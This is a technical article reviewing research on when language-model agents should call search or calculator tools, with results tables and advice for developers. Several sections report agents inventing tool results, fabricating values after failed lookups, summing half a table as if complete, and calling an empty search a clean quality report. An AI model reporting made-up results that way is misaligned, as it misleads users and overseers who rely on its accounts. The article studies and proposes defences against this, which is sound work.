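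They compared never using the tool, always using it, letting the model choose, and making the best choice in hindsight. The hindsight score takes the better of s₀(x) and s₁(x) for each question. No real agent can reliably achieve this score, because it would have to know both results in advance. The percentages in the table show how often the model searched.

| Model | Never | Always | Model's choice | Best in hindsight |
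|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

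For GPT-OSS-120B, always searching raised the score from 0.61 to 0.76, an average utility of 0.15. By the hindsight score, keeping only the searches that helped would have raised it by 0.20, so the harmful searches must have lowered it by 0.05. When the model could choose, it searched for 30% of the questions and got nearly three quarters of the improvement from always searching. It still missed many useful searches, since searching was the best choice for 61% of the questions.

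GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, and always searching raised its score by only 0.01, the net of 0.09 gained on some questions and 0.08 lost on others. When the model chose when to search, it did so for about a third of the questions but scored no better than without search. Search could therefore raise the score by much more than 0.01, but only if the model or the wrapper can pick the questions where it helps.

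Part of that potential is probably due to chance. GPT-5.5's answers varied from run to run, so keeping the better of two attempts without search would also have scored above 0.85. Wu and colleagues ran the open models without this randomness, although the search results and GPT-4o's judgments could still vary.

A paragraph with no checkable claims scores zero, so a model that only writes "I don't know" scores the same as one that gets everything wrong. This probably makes search look more useful for models that admit their limits, because search turns some of their refusals into answers.

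### When search makes a good answer worse

Without search, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 150 paragraphs that scored at least 0.9. Forced search lowered 48 of them (32%) below 0.9. Of the 350 weaker paragraphs, 154 moved to a higher category, from low to middle or from either to high. Of all 500 paragraphs, 58% stayed in the same category, so search often made little difference.

One of the spoiled answers was about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour and got every claim right. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The model then wrote about football and scored 0.58. Its errors included reversing the old and new names of Coventry's stadium, only one of which appeared in the snippets. The search results had moved the model from a subject it could describe accurately to one where it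 filled gaps from memory.

Search did less damage by other measures. Forced search lowered 11% of the GPT-4o ratings that had been perfect for completeness and 8.5% of those that had been perfect for relevance.

The benefit also varied by task. The next table shows two models' scores without the tool and when forced to use it. The tool is web search in the first three rows and a calculator in the others.

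| Task | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs about names and terms | 0.61 → 0.76 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Factual questions from real users | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| Short questions with a fixed answer | 0.38 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.57 |
| Word problems with large numbers | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Products of two to seven numbers | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| Squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits | 0.11 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 1.00 |

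On the short questions, search doubled GPT-OSS-120B's score but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. Old answer keys might explain part of that drop. One question asks for the richest billionaire in China, and a search may well find a newer answer than the one in the key. The judge also had to mark hedged answers wrong, which penalises a model that finds conflicting sources and reports both.

Models are now much better at arithmetic than Goodside's "you can't do math" suggests. GPT-5.5 multiplied ordinary numbers almost perfectly without a calculator and had trouble only with very long ones. With the calculator, both models multiplied the very long numbers perfectly. The calculator helped much less on word problems, because the model still has to work out what to calculate.

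A tool is also useless to a model that can't operate it. Llama 3.2 3B got none of the 1,000 long squares right with or without the calculator. On the word problems, its score fell from 0.18 without the calculator to 0.02 with it.

### Tests that stay hard with search

A test of short factual questions can make lookup seem like a complete solution. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a popular test of this kind. About 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are thought to be wrong, so there is almost no room left for improvement.

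One test starts with 950 questions on law, medicine, research papers and programming, and a second model asks follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, a claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

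Search therefore halved the rate but left many errors. A typical remaining error attributes an invented detail to a real source. One model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described its questions as time-sensitive, although the paper requires answers that don't change. Finding this mistake requires reading the paper, because searching for the title would only confirm that the paper exists.

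Requiring citations probably widens the gap between the two conditions. Without search, the model has to recall references from memory, and it can know a medical guideline well without remembering where it was published. The drop from 60% to 30% therefore reflects both better knowledge and better citations.

Weaker models usually gain more from search. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, shows error rates from 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models on FActScore, a test that checks long answers claim by claim. In the companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the rates for five of these models range only from 1.0% to 5.7%. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five Qwen3 models that had to find and correct errors in a text. Search helped all of them, but the stronger ones improved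 only slightly.

### Running the comparison on one's own agent

A developer can't tell from published results how much lookup will help a particular agent. The developer can copy Wu and colleagues' design, starting with a few hundred questions from real users. Some should be questions the model can probably answer from memory, because those show how much harm search does. Someone should check the answer key shortly before the test and write down the date.

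The developer then runs every question without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to decide whether to use it. Everything else should stay the same, which is difficult. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compared five commercial models with and without their makers' search tools. The system prompt for the search runs had an extra instruction about when to search, and for three of the models the two conditions also used different sequences of calls. The paper therefore warns that its results compare whole products and could change with other instructions.

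For runs without search, the wrapper should remove the tool and every instruction to use it, and state that no search is available. Otherwise the model may make up tool calls, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the metal-printing study. In runs that force a search, the model should write its own query, since bad queries are part of what the test measures. If it doesn't write one, the wrapper can use the user's question as the query, as Wu and colleagues did.

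Evaluations should count technical failures separately. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* reports that 17 of 4,000 runs failed, 16 of them with search. That is too few to matter, but an unreliable search service could make lookup seem much worse than it is.

For short answers, a model can judge whether the answer means the same as the key instead of requiring an exact match. Long answers have to be checked claim by claim. Refusals should be counted separately from errors. The judge needs the full text of the sources. In a small check by Fan and colleagues, a judge that read whole documents agreed with people on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for one that read only search snippets. Two people agreed on 92.5%. They took about ten hours to check ten answers, so most developers can check only a sample by hand.

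The results fit in a small table. Here is an invented example with 200 questions:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 110 | 14 |
| Wrong without search | 30 | 46 |

The agent gets 62% right without search and 70% with it. Choosing in hindsight whether to search for each question would get 77%, because it keeps the 30 answers that search fixed without losing the 14 it broke. If the model chooses when to search and gets only 65%, the developer would do better to force a search every time. If it gets 74%, letting the model choose is more accurate than always searching and uses fewer searches.

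On n questions, if lookup fixes f answers and breaks b, the improvement is (f − b)/n, with a standard error of about √(f + b − (f − b)²/n)/n. Here, the improvement is 8 points with a standard error of 3.3, so the true improvement could plausibly be between 2 and 14 points. A test with 50 questions would have twice the standard error and could easily miss an improvement of this size.

The developer can estimate how much of the hindsight score is luck by running the model a second time without search. If at least one of the two runs without search is right on 67% of the questions, then about 5 of the 15 points between 62% and 77% could come from trying twice. The developer should also read the 14 broken answers. If most of them resemble "Sky Blue", a template that asks the model to put the user's context into the query may help more than a better search engine.

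## Deciding when the model should look something up

Searching every time fixes some answers and breaks others, so a good agent has to choose when to search. It makes a needless call when it looks up something it would have answered correctly from memory. This wastes time and money, and in cases like "Sky Blue" it also makes the answer wrong. The opposite mistake is a missing call, where the agent answers wrongly from memory when a tool would have helped.

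Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the trade-off as an inequality. In slightly simplified form, a call is worth making if

P(right with the tool) − P(right from memory) > c / V,

where c is the extra cost of the call and V is the value of a right answer. If a search costs one cent and a right answer is worth 50 cents, the search pays when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than two percentage points. If a right answer is worth ten dollars, a tenth of a point is enough. For a child's dose of medicine, missing calls therefore matter far more than needless ones. But if the search makes a right answer less likely, the left side is negative and no value of V can justify the call.

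The agent decides without access to either probability. Developers have tried to improve the decision by adding an instruction to the prompt, having the model write out its reasoning before its first action, training the model further, and using a separate detector that reads the model's internal state.

### Needless and missing calls in four small models

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted how often models failed to use a tool they needed and how often they used one they didn't need. They asked four open models each question ten times without a tool. If a model failed even once, they counted it as needing a tool for that question. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it used it. The factual questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.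 The table gives each error as a percentage of all questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: needless | Arithmetic: missing | Facts: needless | Facts: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Both Qwen models use tools too often on arithmetic and too rarely on factual questions, so a general instruction to use tools more often or less often would fix one problem and worsen the other. Qwen3-8B searched for 32% of the factual questions where it needed help and 18% of those where it didn't, so it could tell the two groups apart only slightly.

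The definition of need is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten counts as needing help. Using five attempts instead of ten lowers the average share of factual questions in this group from 28.2% to 22.5%. The count also covers need but not utility, as Wu and colleagues use those terms, so some of the missing calls might not have helped.

### Five instructions, from "mandatory" to "do not use"

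The obvious remedy is to tell the model when to use its tools. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built When2Tool to test how well this works. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks at three levels of difficulty. Depending on the environment, the tasks test whether the model can do a calculation, recall a fact, or follow a long procedure without making a mistake. In one environment, an easy task is to give the year of the first Moon landing, a medium one the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas, and a hard one the year of the "Accord of Velmorath", which exists only in the tool's database.

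Without tools, six open Qwen and Llama models solved on average 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. An ideal agent would therefore skip tools on most easy tasks and use them on nearly all hard ones.

Sun and colleagues compared five versions of the system prompt. One required tool use, one had no instruction about it, one allowed tools "only if necessary", one described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, and one prohibited them. The table shows how the last three changed the results on the single-step tasks, compared with no instruction.

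| Instruction | Difficulty | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in calls per task | Accuracy cost per saved call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if necessary | Easy | −0.3 | −0.09 | 3.5 |
| Only if necessary | Hard | −1.9 | −0.04 | 44.4 |
| Use sparingly | Easy | −6.3 | −0.55 | 11.3 |
| Use sparingly | Hard | −11.1 | −0.35 | 31.5 |
| Do not use | Easy | −18.1 | −0.72 | 25.2 |
| Do not use | Hard | −41.4 | −0.69 | 60.4 |

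The last column divides the loss of accuracy by the calls saved per task. For "use sparingly" on hard tasks, that is 11.1 / 0.35, or about 32 (the table's 31.5 comes from unrounded figures). On 100 hard tasks, the instruction saved 35 calls and produced 11 more wrong answers, about one for every three calls saved. On 100 easy tasks, it saved 55 calls and produced 6 more wrong answers, about one for every nine.

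"Only if necessary" saved only about 4% of all calls. Its cost of 44.4 on hard tasks means little because it comes from dividing one very small change by another. "Use sparingly" saved about 35% of calls, but the model needed many of them. Even under the ban, Qwen3-32B made 451 calls on 2,250 tasks.

The models behind these averages differed widely. With "Use sparingly", the three smaller Qwen models lost between 16 and 19 points. Qwen3-32B lost less than one point with a fifth fewer calls, and Llama-3.3-70B gained one point with 22% fewer. Because the effect depends so much on the model, a developer can't copy the sentence from someone else's template without testing it.

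A more specific instruction has the same difficulty. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested one on models that, when given an unsuitable tool, failed to answer questions they could have answered without it. The instruction was to use a tool only when the question "specifically requires the external information it provides", and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge. This helped the worst-affected models considerably, but it could also discourage calls they needed. Narrower instructions can fail too. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), telling GPT-5 and a Qwen model not to repeat a search in other words barely changed the share of repeated searches.

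### Reasoning before the first call

Sun and colleagues also tested a version of *ReAct*'s written thoughts in which the model first wrote whether it could solve the task alone. This worked fairly well for Qwen3-14B, reducing tool calls by 28% while lowering accuracy by 1.7 points.

Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. The repair call in Yao's program might have fixed some of these runs.

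A plain yes-or-no question doesn't work much better. Cheng and colleagues asked their four models whether a tool was necessary before letting them answer. The replies did little to predict which questions a model would fail, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question. Asking also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B switched between calling the tool and not calling it on nearly half of the arithmetic problems.

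### A detector inside the model

Sun and colleagues then looked for the information in the model's internal state. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. They took these numbers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe on them. A linear probe is a weighted sum:

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers, w holds one weight for each, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Training used 900 tasks, which the researchers had labelled by whether the model failed without tools.

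The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models. Without a tool, a model fails some tasks and solves others. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random failed task a higher score than a random solved one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The wrapper writes the first sentence of the model's reply based on the probe's output, p. If p is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. Reading the probe adds less than a millisecond, because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

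With a threshold of 0.5, this avoided 38% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. "Use sparingly" had avoided about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe's results also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and often ignored the opening sentence, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points.

The paper's title says the model already "knows" when it needs help, but the probe may partly be detecting surface features of the question, since When2Tool's hard tasks look hard, with twelve-digit numbers and invented names. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. They report that the probe also worked within each level of difficulty, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.96, so it was doing more than separating hard tasks from easy ones.

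The signal is weaker for factual questions, which matter most for lookup. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, the When2Tool probe reached only 0.68 to 0.80 without retraining. Cheng and colleagues used a similar probe to force or block tool calls, which removed 61% to 77% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic but only 35% to 45% on facts. They point out that a long sum looks difficult, whereas a question about an obscure person may look just like one about a famous person.

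Sun and colleagues also tried their method with real searches. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B made 404 searches with the probe instead of 802, and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. That gain is seven questions, which could easily be chance, and the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory, without the probe, reduced the searches from 802 to 367 and left accuracy at 26.0%. Nobody has explained why this instruction more than halved the number of searches.

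The probe also needs access to the model's internal state, which companies don't offer through their APIs. One substitute is to ask the model whether it can solve the task without tools and use the probability of the word "No" as the score. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 87.1% right with this score and 90.4% with the probe. With no intervention, it got 89.2% right with 0.94 calls.

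### Where the habit of calling comes from

A model's tendency to call tools comes partly from the prompt's explanation of how to call them. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to begin its reply to a coding request with a tool call. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the probability was 0.85. When they removed the part that explains the format of a call, it fell below one in a million, which makes sense, since the model then had no description of what to write. When they kept only that part, the probability rose to almost exactly 1.

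The user's wording can cancel this suggestion. With the full prompt, replacing "write" with a verb such as "discuss" lowered the probability to 0.004. Gong and colleagues chose their main examples because the verb mattered in them, so other requests may be less sensitive to it. If a developer knows that a tool is irrelevant to a conversation, removing its description is probably more reliable than asking the model not to use it.

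Zeng and colleagues propose two further causes. The first is that models misjudge what they know. The researchers had models answer maths problems 1,024 times without tools to measure how well they could do alone. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 tool calls on problems it nearly always got right by itself, and often made none on problems it almost never got right.

The second cause is training that rewards only the final answer. Such training sets the cost c in the inequality to zero, so even a tiny gain justifies a call. During this kind of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. When Zeng and colleagues subtracted a small penalty for each call from the reward, calls in the final tests fell by 66.7%, from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell by 60.7% and accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

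Commercial models have a milder version of the habit. On school maths problems, six leading models averaged 0.53 tool calls per problem on those they could mostly solve alone and 0.58 on the others. With tools, their accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on the easier problems and rose from 16% to 46% on the harder ones. Both changes are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers appear to have used the same runs to sort the problems and to measure baseline accuracy, so problems with lucky runs would have been put in the easier group.

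The first cause may not conflict with the claim that models already know when they need a tool, because Zeng and colleagues infer the misjudgement from the models' behaviour. A model that has the information but doesn't use it would behave the same way. The probes favour this second explanation for arithmetic. For factual questions, where the probes do worse, both explanations may be partly right.

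Training can make models call tools less often, depending on what it teaches them to do. Zeng and colleagues trained models to prefer correct solutions with few calls over correct solutions with many. This cut calls by 82.8% for one model and 22.7% for another, and slightly improved accuracy. Sun and colleagues instead trained three models to imitate good decisions about when to call a tool, and only one made clearly fewer calls afterwards. The two studies used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Zeng and colleagues also tested only Python on maths problems, so their results may not carry over to search.

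### Five commercial products and the word "recent"

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* examined how commercial products decide when to search. It used 200 multiple-choice questions with well-known answers and 200 about details from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. The right decision was to answer the first set directly and search for the second. Every question also included the option "Not enough information to answer".

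The table shows how often each product searched. The last two columns separate news questions that contained a time cue, such as "2025", "November" or "recent", from those that did not.

| Product | Well-known facts | News | News, no time cue | News, with time cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 82% | 98% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 77% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 66% | 62% |
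| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 2% | 34% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did excellently at deciding when to search, perhaps partly because many questions contained time cues, such as the word "recent". These cues appeared in 117 of the news questions but only one of the well-known ones, so a program that searched whenever it found one would also have looked fairly good. The study scores each product on the news questions by adding a point for a search followed by a right answer and subtracting one for not searching, unless the product answered correctly for the right reason. It then divides the total by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 and Grok 0.73 overall, but 0.58 and 0.57 on questions without a time cue.

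Mistral Small made a different mistake, which was searching too rarely. It searched for only 39 news questions and got 38 of them right. For 90 others, it chose "Not enough information" without searching, although its search tool could have found the information. A template could address this by telling the model to search before choosing that answer.

The study has serious flaws, most of which it reports. The prompt for the search runs instructed the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, which may partly explain why Mistral searched sparingly. GPT-5 mini never received that prompt, and Grok's prompt contained a stray sentence about invoices. Since the two behaved almost identically, they probably searched selectively because of training or the vendors' own settings, but this compares only two products. The program marked Gemini 2.5 Flash as having searched every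 time, whether or not it had, so the table omits it. Haiku often declined to answer after searching, perhaps because the search results never reached its final answer.

Some of the questions were also poor. One answer key gives Sunday, 18 November 2025 as a premiere date, although that day was a Tuesday. Another question asks which precious metal fell to a certain price in rupees, and a model can guess the metal from the price. Each product answered each question once, and all five date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The effect of the time cue is the most useful result, because it comes from comparing each product with itself.

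It also affects the earlier advice to put "As of December 2026," in front of questions about current facts. The phrase is a time cue, so it may well make the model search more often, including for facts that haven't changed. A developer who adds it should count the searches as well as the right answers.

### A rule to search first

A vendor can also make most of the decision for the model. A user-posted comparison on Diffchecker, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, contains what appears to be text extracted from the prompts of Anthropic's chat application. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions it uses with web search on, so this wording is unconfirmed. According to the text, Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and confidence "is not an excuse to skip search".

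This rule bases the decision to search on the subject of the question instead of the model's memory. For example, the model can decide to search for the leader of a country because leaders change, without judging whether it remembers the right name. The text also lists prices, laws and the newest product in a category. Questions about such facts often contain no time cue, and three of the four products in the table searched less when the cue was missing.

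The rule causes many needless calls, since most countries have the same leader as last month. By the inequality at the start, this is reasonable for a company that loses more from a confidently wrong answer than from a slow one. However, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that although search improves answers to answerable questions, it makes models worse at declining unanswerable ones. The rule also doesn't help with obscure facts about the past, which a model may get just as wrong.

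Other vendors use longer lists of conditions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the search instructions in public copies of three OpenAI prompts and found that those for GPT-5.3-chat were the most detailed and covered the widest range of situations that call for a search. No published test compares the two approaches.

### What "you can't do math" can do

Goodside's sentence encourages the model to call the tool, so its effect depends on whether the model already calls it too little or too much. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't use it on 39% of the arithmetic problems, so a sentence like this might improve it a lot. For Qwen3-8B that share was only 3.5%, and it made needless calls on another 38%, so the sentence could hardly help and might add needless calls. The description of the tool's format in Goodside's prompt may well have a larger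 effect than the statement of limits. Nobody has tested the two separately on GPT-3 or on a current model.

We can't expect the sentence to separate questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. The When2Tool instructions mostly raised or lowered the number of calls at every level of difficulty, and "only if necessary", which leaves the decision to the model, had almost no effect. Goodside's next sentence is better than these because it gives a criterion: whether a person could do the calculation in their head. When2Tool didn't test an instruction of this kind, so its results may understate how well a clear criterion would work.

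A statement of limits is most likely to work when the model can recognise from the question alone that a limit applies, as with "you can't multiply long numbers reliably" or "you can't know today's prices". "You sometimes get obscure facts wrong" is less likely to help, because the model may not recognise that a fact is obscure. For that kind of limit, a developer who cares more about accuracy than cost can require a search for every question of a certain type, such as those that ask for a date or a figure.

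The wrapper can also handle the clearest cases without leaving the decision to the model. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can detect a multiplication of two long numbers in the user's question, run the calculator, and add the result to the prompt before the first call to the model.

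## Invented tool results and how to prevent them

Even with a working tool, a model may answer with a value that the tool never returned. This can happen when the wrapper never runs the call, when the tool runs but returns nothing usable, or when the call contains an invented name and finds nothing.

### A final answer before the tool has run

Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson from a course on agents, demonstrates the basic failure. A Llama 4 model with a weather tool has to report the weather in London. It writes a correct tool call, then an observation that London is partly cloudy at 12°C, then a final answer with the same weather. It generates all of this in a single response, before the wrapper has run anything. As in the Utzon example, a made-up result is the most natural continuation. Once the invented temperature is in the context, the model bases its answer on it as it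 would on a real one. Setting "Observation:" as the stop sequence prevents this by ending generation before the model can write a result.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted invented tool results from 13 models. The models used simulated tools for weather, calendars, patient records and shopping, in a text-based ReAct loop without a stop sequence. The wrapper's parser, which sorts the output into actions and answers, gave priority to "Final Answer:". If a model wrote both an action and a final answer, the wrapper returned the answer and never ran the action.

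The table gives percentages of runs for eight of the models. An invented result here means the answer reported something from a tool when no tool had returned anything.

| Model | Called a tool | Invented a result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 14.5 |
| Hermes 3 (8B) | 37 | 42.5 |
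| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 38.5 |

These rates are lower bounds, because the program that counted invented tool results missed about a third of the cases that a judge model found. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 65.5% when measured with the judge model.

The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call. The parser's rule caused almost all of the missing calls, because in 462 of these runs a single output contained both a tool request and a final answer. The judge found an invented result in 272 of the 469 runs. Most of the other answers were presumably refusals, placeholders or statements of what the model was going to do, which Gurram did not count as inventions.

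The same model can behave very differently with another interface. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in the text loop and in 93.5% with native tool calling. At most 6.5% of its native runs could therefore contain a result invented without a call, compared with at least 17% in the text loop. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, so their individual rates are a poor guide to current models. But any wrapper with the same parser rule can still discard a call the model has written.

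Simulating the tools doesn't seem to cause the invented results. Four OpenAI models did 80 other tasks with both simulated and real tools, and they invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

An evaluation that only looks for expected words can miss invented tool results. Gurram's benchmark came with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and an invented forecast for Mumbai contains the right words. A program that looked for such words gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a score of 63.4%. When Gurram compared the same runs with what the tools would have returned, the score was 5.6%.

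### Tools that run but return nothing usable

A stop sequence doesn't help when the wrapper runs the call and the tool returns an empty field. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this case separately. The researchers invented 16 company systems, such as a bank and a warehouse, and asked for exact values, such as an account balance. The wrapper forced the model to call the right tool, which returned the same unusable result however often the model retried. The systems were fictional, so the model couldn't supply the value from memory either, and the only correct response was to report that the lookup had failed.

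The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the value from the tool. It gave a misleading answer to 97 of 688 questions, or 14.1%. In all but one of these it presented a value, and in the remaining one it gave a false reason for declining. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

| Tool result | Misleading answers |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", value replaced by [REDACTED] | 45.3% |
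| Status "ok", garbled value such as #Zx!! | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", requested field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "error", server error or timeout | 0% |

With this prompt, the model reported every failure that came with an error status. It gave misleading answers only when the status was "ok" and it had to work out the failure from the content.

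The high fabrication rate for redacted values probably overstates the problem, because it combines two kinds of answer. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication if it makes up a balance, such as $4,182.30, or if it repeats the placeholder and gives the balance as "[REDACTED]". A person would rarely believe the second kind, though a program that reads the agent's output might store it as a balance.

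Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none explained what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine frameworks, the model gave misleading answers in 24.7% of cases. That figure is hard to compare with the 14.1% because the test procedure was slightly different.

### A line that lets the model report the failure

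The defence that worked best in the study asks the model to write one line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The instruction lists the results that count as failures, including errors, nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Sethi and colleagues call it a single sentence, though it has about 60 words. They compared it with other changes to the prompt on the same 688 questions:

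| Prompt | Misleading answers |
|---|---|
| Order to base the answer on the tool's value | 14.1% |
| No order | 10.2% |
| Order replaced by an instruction to check the result | 4.5% |
| Order kept, with an instruction to check the result | 6.5% |
| Order kept, with the status line | 0.9% |

Removing the instruction to trust the tool takes away one reason to state a value, but the user has still asked for a balance, and the usual reply is to give one. If the model first writes "FAILED" on the status line, a balance on the next line would contradict it, so the model becomes more likely to explain the failure than to state a balance. Similarly, GPT-4o kept to a false knowledge cutoff more often when it first restated the cutoff in its output.

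Sethi and colleagues conclude that the important part is naming a state the model can be in instead of answering. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming that state, because the instruction also lists the kinds of failure and makes the model judge the result before it answers. The order to trust the tool may also matter more for other models. On three smaller or open models, the prompt with the order produced 6 to 17 points more fabrication than the prompt without it, and the researchers don't seem to have tried the status line on those models.

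A bigger gap is that every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. Before adding the line, a developer should test it on questions where the tool works and count how many good results the model rejects.

### Half a table looks like a whole one

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) used longer tasks in which the agent could often find the data elsewhere. Four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server while a program made selected calls fail. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

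Partial data of this kind was the worst fault for every agent. Across the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of runs. With partial data, the share was 38.3%. When agents had no permission to open a file, it was 15.3%, and 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report of failure. DeepSeek-V4, which did best overall, still gave such answers in 27.2% of its partial-data runs. The true rate for partial data is probably higher, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered.

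Cut-off text was the least harmful of Sethi and colleagues' "ok" results, which seems to conflict with this. But their text stopped before the requested value, so the omission was detectable, whereas a table missing half its rows gives no such sign. Kaynar and colleagues count every wrong answer as fabrication, including ordinary mistakes, which may partly explain why even error messages led to some fabrication in their study.

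To test whether the content caused the difference, the researchers kept the tasks and the failing call the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| Tool result | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

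A plain refusal therefore led to more correct answers than half the data did, presumably because it made the agents look for another source.

Agents that retried a failing call more often fabricated results less often. For faults that no retry could fix, 20.7% of runs with at most one retry ended in fabrication, compared with 7.0% of runs with three or more. This doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because calls that return partial data never visibly fail, so those runs all fall into the group with few retries and raise its rate. When Kaynar and colleagues looked only at permission and login errors, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. A retry is better understood as a sign that the agent has noticed the fault. Retrying also rarely solved the task, and 10.9% of runs with three or more retries ended in a correct answer.

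Writing out their reasoning helped the agents notice problems with tool results. Without it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% when the data was partial, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

### The station called BOND-1

A model can also invent an argument in a tool call. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a factory assistant that had to report quality problems at the bonding station. The model, Qwen3-32B, searched the database for station "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4, so the search returned no rows. The model treated the empty result as an absence of failures and reported excellent quality, although the bonding station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

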